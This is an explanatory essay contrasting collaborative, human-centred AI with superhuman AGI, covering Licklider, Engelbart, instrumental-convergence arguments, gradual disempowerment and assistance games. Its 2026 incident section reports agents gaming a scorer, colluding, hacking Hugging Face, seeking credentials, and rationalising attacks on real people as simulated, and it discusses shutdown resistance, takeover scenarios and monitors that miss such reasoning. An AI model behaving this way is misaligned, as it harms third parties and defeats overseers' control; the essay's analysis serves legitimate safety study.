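# Collaborative AI as a human-centred alternative to superhuman artificial general intelligence

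## Two aims for AI: matching people or working with them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across most tasks. Many researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AI as capable as its developers could improve itself.

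Followers of a second tradition, nearly as old as the field, instead want computers that work with people, while people set the goals and steer what happens. Which aim prevails affects who keeps a job and who holds power. Some critics of AGI also have a graver worry, that a superhuman system might decide to harm humanity.

### A goal measured against people

The best-known definition of AGI is from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, a company trying to build it: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the general definition because matching people is not enough, but looser because only work with a market value counts. It also requires autonomy, so a system that made every engineer ten times as productive but needed an engineer at every step would not be AGI.

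In the competitor model, AI progress means building machines that can equal, beat and replace people. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) traces the goal of human-like AI to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, in which a machine succeeds if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Later benchmarks work similarly. Developers pick a task that people already do, record how well people do it, and improve the machine until it reaches that score. Whether or not they meant to, they have measured how well the machine can substitute for a person, so an employer can then use it in the person's place. Tasks that nobody does yet have no human score to beat, so these benchmarks give developers little reason to look for them.

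The expectation that the machine would then surpass people is also old. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Time* in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, as the economist Daron Acemoglu recalls in Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025). Minsky expected the machine to reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself.

Economists call these two aims automation and augmentation. Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do. Brynjolfsson holds that both can bring enormous benefits, but that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too strong an incentive to automate. The two can overlap, since a machine that automates a tedious task may augment the person who used to do it.

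### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who later founded the Pentagon office that funded much early computer research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described a record he had kept of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw what he needed within seconds.

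Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also observed that his choice of problems had depended far more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual ability. If the same is true of other scientists, a machine that took over the clerical work would change which questions they ask as well as how quickly they answer them.

Computers in 1960 could do little of this. A user had to foresee every alternative, take the problem to a programmer and wait, perhaps for days. Licklider wanted the machine to help while a person was still working out what the problem was, and to help fast enough for decisions that could not wait. In his division of labour, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the very improbable situations for which the computer had no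 routine. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations and plot the results however the person wanted. It could also attempt diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a "clearly secondary" role.

Licklider did not count every system that involved people as what he called symbiosis. In some large control systems of his day, engineers had set out to automate everything and fallen short, so operators did whatever was left over. He remarked that these people were "there more to help than to be helped".

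In the summary of his paper, Licklider predicted that a partnership between a person and a computer would perform intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. Stefik (2023), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, credits him with the stronger prediction that the pair would also outperform the computer alone. The difference hardly mattered in 1960, when a computer alone could do so little, but it matters now. Experimenters call it augmentation when a person with AI outperforms the person alone, and synergy when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

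Licklider thought the partnership would be temporary. He expected machines eventually to outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he conceded the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

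This concession is a problem for anyone who cites Licklider against AGI, as Acemoglu does in Prospect. Licklider argued for partnership because people were flexible, while computers were fast and accurate but tied to their programs. That argument weakens as machines become more flexible. Anyone who wants the partnership to continue even then needs another reason for it, for instance that people should keep making certain decisions even if machines would make better ones.

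### Engelbart's programme

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such time limit. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the Air Force, defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart gave the example of an architect who designs a building at a screen with help from a computer he called a "clerk". The architect marks an excavation in a hillside, specifies floors and walls, moves the structure about five feet, and checks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it does not propose a building of its own.

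Engelbart thought that native intelligence was seldom what held people back. People solve hard problems by breaking them into small steps, with four kinds of help: physical artifacts, language, methods and training. He therefore wanted to improve the whole system, meaning a trained person together with all of these. Work on AGI measures the computer by itself. Engineers who follow Engelbart have no use for that measure, because the computer is only one part of the system they are trying to improve.

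Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to speed up the next round. He proposed to start with tools for computer programming, and he made his own team the first test subjects, a strategy he called bootstrapping. According to Stefik, Licklider's office helped pay for the work. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* credits the laboratory with the computer mouse, hypermedia (documents joined by links) and groupware (software for working together). The team showed its early results in a famous public demonstration in 1968.

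The Doug Engelbart Institute is not a neutral judge of Engelbart's work, but Acemoglu also credits the mouse, hypertext and the internet to ideas about people and machines complementing each other. These inventions show that designing for human ability can produce very important technology. They are weaker evidence that people came to think better, which was Engelbart's goal. The institute reports that he considered people's habits, methods and organisations much harder to change than their tools.

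### The argument of "How AI Fails Us"

Sixty years after Licklider, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) used this contrast to criticise the direction of the AI industry. It examined the goals and practice of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, and found them committed to competition with humans, autonomy and centralisation. The seven co-authors included the economist Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan.

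Their complaint about competition is partly economic. They reason that a machine does not replace people if it is far worse or far better than they are at a task, so laboratories concentrate their effort at the level where substitution is greatest. The claim about far better machines looks doubtful. As the co-authors themselves mention, clerks who did arithmetic for a living lost their work after calculating machines became far better at it. Their objection to treating automation as the goal is more convincing, because that goal leads developers to neglect tools that would give people new things to do.

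The co-authors argue against autonomy on the grounds that intelligence is social. People solve problems with knowledge, language and institutions that they get from others. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools only very slowly where they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering together. On this view, engineers who try to build a mind that works independently have misunderstood the human intelligence they are copying.

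The co-authors also appeal to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. The longer a system pursues a measured goal without correction, the more it can go wrong in this way. They therefore prefer limited systems that remain closely tied to human communication.

Human minds may well depend on company, but the argument from social intelligence does not show that a machine needs *human* company. Copies of an AI system can exchange results with one another and draw on everything that people have written down. This objection does not affect the argument from Goodhart's law, which concerns who notices and corrects a mistake and does not depend on what intelligence is.

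The argument about power starts from how laboratories claim credit. A laboratory that wants to show what its machine can do unaided has reason to put more money and computing power into it and to involve fewer people, because outside help makes the result less impressive. Siddarth and colleagues point to the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. They liken the sum per employee to the investment that each Soviet central planner controlled in 1975. Behind this colourful comparison is a real argument that a small group controlling so much will lack knowledge that people elsewhere have, and will write its own values into the result.

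The co-authors thought algorithms were unlikely to gain an advantage soon in many areas of human work, but progress since 2021 has undermined that expectation. The worry about power does not depend on that expectation, and if anything more capable machines make it more pressing. OpenAI now addresses this worry directly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a world in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from AGI towards questions of power, although the company's stated mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman's main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AGI, and he also wants democratic processes for key decisions about AI. Access alone would not satisfy the critics, who want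 the public to have a say in what gets built.

They ask funders to support many projects that complement people, let people help set goals, and build on one another, and they decline to name one correct path. Their examples of success include Wikipedia and Taiwan's use of digital tools in its democracy. Neither is an AI system in the usual sense, and the proposal is better as a guide for funders than as a design.

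They also praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it did something that people were bad at and medical researchers needed. Yet it came from one of the laboratories they criticise, and it complements people through the choice of task, making its predictions without their help.

### Three senses of "human-centred"

AlphaFold shows why the label "human-centred" causes confusion. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, finds four themes tangled together under it, and one of them is the use of human performance as a benchmark. A laboratory could thus call its work human-centred while following the competitor model. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses the term for AI that developers make both for and with humans, and insists that humans keep ultimate authority. That definition combines three separate conditions:

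- **Goals:** the AI serves ends that people have.
- **Authority:** people keep the power to decide.
- **Participation:** people take part in the work itself.

Suppose doctors ask an autonomous system for a cancer cure. It reads the literature, designs the molecules, runs the robotic laboratory and finds a cure, with no scientist contributing after the first request. The system has served a human goal, but nobody has participated in the work. Whether people kept their authority depends on details such as whether anyone could have stopped the work and who decides whether patients get the drug. People can also participate without having much authority, as Licklider's control-room operators did when they worked all day but decided rather little.

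Participation may matter, even though a patient would want the cure either way, and one reason is that it maintains skill. Guest gives the example of a child who uses a calculator before learning to add and so may never learn, while an adult who already knows how to add isn't harmed in this way. People who stop taking part in a kind of work may in time lose the ability to judge it, and would then have little real authority over it.

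OpenAI's current plan meets the conditions unevenly, promising people goals and authority but much less participation. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company describes deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people. It also expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, although it wants such systems to work alongside its researchers for now. This resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, with one large difference. Each round of improvement in his laboratory was supposed to make the people more capable, whereas in OpenAI's plan the machines improve and people choose the direction.

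"Collaborative AI" has no agreed definition either. Here it means AI designed to do a task jointly with people, who set its goals and steer the work. Some researchers require more. Stefik adopts ten requirements from research on human teams, including that a machine collaborator maintain a shared understanding with its partners, repair misunderstandings, behave predictably, accept direction and negotiate goals. He judged that the AI of 2023 fell short. Others distrust the idea of a machine teammate because, as Xu reports, they fear that people who treat AI as a colleague will give up oversight that they would keep over a tool.

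The proposals below also differ on whether AI should become superhuman at all. Some would limit how autonomous, general or intelligent it gets. Others accept superintelligence, or even aim for it, and look for ways to keep people in charge of it, which makes collaboration part of the route to superhuman AI.

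## The fear that a superhuman AI would decide to harm people

One reason to prefer collaboration to superhuman AI is fear of what a superhuman system might do, and much of the public shares that fear. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines mild and strong concern, and it doesn't show what respondents thought would happen. Some may have pictured a machine that comes to hate its makers, but researchers who share the fear seldom mean that.

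### Hostility, harm as a means, and indifference

A property developer might poison the foxes in a wood because he hates them or because they keep digging up his foundations. Or he might clear the trees for houses without considering the foxes at all. The foxes die in all three cases, but only the developer who hates them would go looking for more foxes in the next wood.

"An AI decides to harm people" can mean three things. The AI may be hostile, with harm as its goal. It may use harm as a means to another goal, hurting people because they are in the way or because hurting them is useful. Or it may be indifferent, in which case it doesn't decide to harm people but chooses a plan that harms them, giving no weight to the damage.

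The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual reason for not expecting a superhuman AI to be hostile. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he warned against reading human motives into machines. Even an alien would probably have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and it would have no grudges unless something in its making put them there. The same reasoning also undermines the idea that a very intelligent machine would naturally be kind.

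Hostility is still possible. Somebody could deliberately train a system to be hostile. Companies also now train models on human writing, which contains plenty of revenge and ambition. Bostrom wrote before this became the normal method. But the main argument for the fear doesn't depend on hostility, which makes it harder to dismiss.

### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave in harmful ways. Bostrom made the argument more general, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied it to today's AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The versions differ in detail but share three premises: a capable enough system pursues a goal, the goal is not quite what people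 wanted, and almost any goal gives the system reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.

**A capable system pursues a goal.** In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He expected such a system to become more consistent as it improved itself, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg without ever ending up better off by its own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids every such trap must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a single scale of preferences, called a utility function.

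Bostrom was more cautious. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that real systems will become single-minded maximisers.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on training. A company that rewards a model for solving hard problems also rewards the habits that help solve them, such as planning, trying again after a failure and finding a way round obstacles. This is the better argument, because customers now pay for agents, AI systems that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An agent that works on a task all night fits the premise rather well, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

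Part of the fear is that the AI's goal would not quite match ours. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and have no goal except calculating the decimals of pi.

*The domain of orthogonality*, an essay on the GreaterWrong website, raises the objection that many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals would be impossible if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. Bostrom had tried to preempt this objection by arguing that a system might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths, so those truths would not restrain it. Anyone who hopes that intelligence will bring goodness would therefore have to show that skill at planning brings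 moral understanding.

The thesis only establishes that high intelligence can be combined with harmful goals. Bostrom himself noted that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that harmful goals are likely because engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and its goals are a by-product of that process rather than something engineers write in line by line. Evolution shaped people in a similar way. It favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that satisfy the same taste without providing energy.

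The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because engineers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it, and evolution has no such process. Engineers can do this only if the fault shows up before the system is powerful enough to make it disastrous. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about whether faults will show up that early.

**Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while switched off, so a capable one would act to prevent shutdown. More computers and energy would help it play better, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to take them from other people. If engineers put up barriers, the robot would treat them as more problems to solve. He compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

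Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many different agents are likely to adopt them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can pursue such an aim without feeling an urge to. People feel no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

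His version has more conditions than popular accounts suggest. An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. It may have no good reason to pursue resources if getting them would use up more than they are worth to it, or if powerful rivals already hold them. But even an agent with a modest goal might keep gathering resources. A system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make and check them, then gather more resources to check again, since each check slightly raises the odds that it has succeeded. It would stop only if something else were worth more to it than the next check.

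Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI could harm people as a means, by removing them as threats, or through indifference, by using up what they need to live while pursuing something unrelated.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post by the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, questions an assumption behind this conclusion, that for a goal-seeking machine the goal will always justify the means. Most people pursue their goals within limits, and designers can try to train limits into a machine. Omohundro would not have disagreed, since he described tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. He ended his talk hoping for systems that combined intelligence with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. They believe that a superintelligence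 built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

### Testing the argument on the incidents of 2026

For years there was little evidence to test the argument against. In 2026 several laboratories found that their AI agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and investigators could read what the agents had written while working.

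The largest case began in July, when OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a piece of data. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines these events. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

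Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the exercise. They soon found out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they might learn there how the scorer worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also concluded that seemingly impossible tasks appeared to have motivated the cheating.

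The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. The team had no time to check these labels carefully, but the pattern resembles the argument's premises. The agents pursued a passing score with great persistence when the testers wanted an honest solution, and many sought resources that might be useful later.

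The agents showed no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. These concerns rarely changed much. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

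Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, several of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because other agents could use the information. Bostrom's version of the theory allows for this, since he thought that software that is easy to copy might have little reason to preserve any single copy. But a theory that fits both survival and self-sacrifice predicts less than it first appears to. Some of the agents also described this behaviour as altruism towards their peers, which sounds more like an idea learned from human writing than a calculation about final goals.

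Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined four incidents of its own in September. In Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, the company explains that the test instructions had told the models they had no internet access, while a mistake in the setup had in fact connected them. The models then responded to reality in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran the case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.
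- **An internal research model** stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real. In most reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. In reruns it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic diagnosed two faults. One was recklessness, a readiness to continue the task even when this could do harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. It was judging its own products, although it has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

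Another case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model attacked a real software project and tried to manipulate its maintainer, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The conditions were unusually permissive. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters to learn what they can do.

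Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the case in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Editing the summary to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often still reasoned that the person was simulated. It never mistook a simulated person for a real one, though honest confusion would presumably have produced some errors in both directions.

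These results are slightly at odds with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence did stop Mythos 5. The scenarios differed, and a sentence in a summary may be easier to explain away than evidence in the surroundings. The behaviour also varies between models. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI case, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

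The incidents are good evidence that an AI agent can harm people without malice. The harm to the software maintainer was a means to an end, because the maintainer was an obstacle, and Hugging Face suffered largely because the agents prioritised a score over its security. The incidents are not, however, evidence that any system intends to harm humanity. Anthropic looked for wider goals and found none, and the motives that Wijk and colleagues catalogued concern scores, credentials and helping other agents.

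But their investigation could not rule out worse behavior. Its agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. It covered mainly one week, and the team could not question the model behind most of the activity. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to these limits and to OpenAI's power to redact the report.

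In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents that secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. One reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task.

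The reply describes the agents well but is not very reassuring, because the argument from instrumental goals requires only that an agent try very hard to complete a task. A stronger reason for doubt is that the agents' goals were tied to a test that would soon end. A takeover of the kind Cotra describes would need many agents to keep a shared aim for months, across several generations of models. In July, agents near the end of their runs passed their work on to others, which hints at this kind of persistence but falls far short of a lasting conspiracy.

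### AI as a normal technology, and the people who use it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this way of thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions had to adapt to them. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to affect the world. They argue that people decide how much power to grant and can keep control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, so collaboration of a sort would be the normal result of automation.

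They also answer the paperclip story directly. They argue that nobody would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved itself on smaller jobs, and that a machine that followed instructions to absurd lengths would fail long before then. But Bostrom had already described how a system might cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal and turn dangerous only when circumstances changed, in which case its good record would be misleading.

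The incidents of 2026 offer some support to both sides. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. That counts against relying on earlier tests. Yet Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, which is an ordinary safety measure. The company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors.

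Some checks may get weaker as models get better at producing convincing justifications for their actions. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for safeguards that do not depend on what the model writes, such as a disconnected network.

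Others think the danger comes from the people and firms who use AI. They argue that talk of machines making decisions lets companies off too lightly, because people connected the agents to the internet, switched off safety filters and set tasks that nobody could complete. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply run its tests on machines with no outside connection. People can also misuse AI deliberately, as when a criminal or a government tells it to cause harm and it does so. Another danger of this kind is a few laboratories holding too much power, which worries Siddarth and colleagues.

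All this is correct about responsibility, but it is compatible with the fear of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. A careless firm is the sort of firm that would release a misaligned agent. Misalignment and misuse differ more in their remedies. An AI that does whatever its user wants would help prevent misalignment but would do little to prevent misuse.

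### Losing control without a decision

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without a scheming AI or a malicious user. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but much of human influence gets its force from this dependence.

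AI could end firms' and governments' dependence on people gradually, through steps that each seem sensible. A firm might replace staff because its competitors have. A ministry might let AI draft rules that officials no longer have time to understand. People might get more of their news, art and company from machines. Even if each AI does just what its owner asks, wealth and decisions could shift towards systems that run without people, leaving ordinary people with less and less to bargain with. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes tends to have less reason to listen to them.

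The changes would reinforce one another. Firms that depend on AI would have money to spend on politics, and politicians would write rules that suit those firms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave humanity unable to change course, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no person or AI ever decided to harm anyone.

People might notice and vote for a different course while they still could, and they might also tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. But a country that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals, and voters who had come to depend on AI for income and information would be in a weak position to insist. The argument is hard to test because the early stages look much like ordinary automation. It depends less on what goes on inside a machine, so better-behaved models would not be enough to prevent the outcome it predicts.

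### What a collaborative design would change

Collaborative AI would weaken some of these arguments but not others, most clearly by reducing AI's autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding their task, and a person who read each step before it happened could have stopped them. Companies can choose to work this way, and some critics want governments to require it.

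Keeping people in charge takes human attention. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI computing, at list prices, to analyse the transcripts over six days, and they had to delegate most of the reading to AI. Nobody can be a real partner to 1,200 agents at once. A design that keeps people in charge therefore has to limit how much work the AI does between human decisions. Otherwise people will approve steps they have no time to understand.

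Giving the AI bounded tasks instead of open-ended goals would remove the most extreme reasons to gather resources, such as calculating pi for ever, but it would not be enough. In the exercises of 2026, each agent had only one piece of data to find, yet hundreds of them still went after other people's credentials. Bostrom had suggested this problem with his example of the 32 paperclips. A bounded task also needs limits on the means, and the agent has to treat those limits as part of the task.

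Keeping AI from becoming superior to people would prevent it from defeating humanity as a whole, but not from causing smaller disasters. The AI agents of 2026 did serious damage without being superintelligent. A collaborative design also does not have to include this limit. Licklider, for example, expected the machines to overtake their human partners.

Participation is the main protection against gradual disempowerment, because people who do necessary work keep some bargaining power. This protection lasts only while firms have a reason to employ them. If the AI alone does the job better and more cheaply, competition will push people out of the partnership unless laws, customs or customers prevent it.

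Even with all of these changes, an AI that works beside a person can still pursue something a little different from what that person wants. If its developers reward it for winning approval, for example, it may learn to flatter its partner or hide its own mistakes, and a trusting partner is easily misled. Some researchers would therefore change the goal itself, by building machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

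## Assistance games: machines that serve goals people hold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, thinks AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel time, for example, and a chess program maximises its chance of winning. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that this approach gets more dangerous as machines get more capable, because people can rarely write down everything they care about.

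King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would need to eat. Russell's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that social media companies have already made this kind of mistake. Their algorithms are designed to maximize clicks, and they can get more clicks by changing users to make them more predictable. He thinks this may have contributed to political extremism.

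Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence that researchers borrowed from people. A person acts intelligently if their actions are likely to achieve their own objectives. That is a reasonable standard for people, who are entitled to objectives of their own. Machines have no such entitlement, so Russell thinks they should pursue ours, which are in our heads and not in the machine. He therefore proposed three principles for designers:

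1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of evidence about them.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" includes commands, requests, choices and even doing nothing.

Most of the novelty is in the second principle. Since the 1980s AI researchers have accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world, but they mostly kept assuming it could be certain about its objective. This assumption is often harmless, because a machine that can never learn more about its objective may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as its goal. Uncertainty changes what the machine should do only if it can still learn, because people's behaviour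 is then useful evidence about its objective.

Russell wants a design for AI that stays safe at any level of intelligence. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise world output almost tenfold by giving everyone a respectable standard of living. His proposal is therefore a route to superhuman AI, but with a different goal built into the machine.

### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given the idea a mathematical form, with Russell as a co-author. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person (H) and a robot (R), and the following parts:

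- **States and actions:** a set of world states *S*, a set of actions for the person and another for the robot.
- **Dynamics:** a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- **Reward:** a function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players share. The parameter θ describes what the person wants, and only the person observes it.
- **Prior:** a probability distribution *P*₀ over starting states and values of θ, which both players know.
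- **Discount factor:** a number γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The players try to maximise the expected total of their shared reward, discounting each later step by a further factor of γ. The robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, and approval is only evidence about θ, so the robot gains nothing by tricking the person into approving of bad work. The robot also should not copy the person's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

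Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how cooperation follows from this. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But the robot would infer a strong preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers a weak preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same choice is best whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

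The person in this example is teaching, although nobody programmed a rule about teaching into the game. The robot likewise needs no rule telling it to watch or ask. It has a reason to watch because the person's actions carry information about θ, and a reason to ask whenever the answer is likely to improve its choices enough to justify the interruption. It also has a reason to leave things alone if it doesn't know whether the person values them. For example, a cleaning robot that can't tell whether a pile of papers is rubbish should leave it there until it finds out.

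### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off, which a machine with a fixed goal would normally lack. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Russell's group, models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

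Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its options are then worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Waiting for a well-informed person to decide:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

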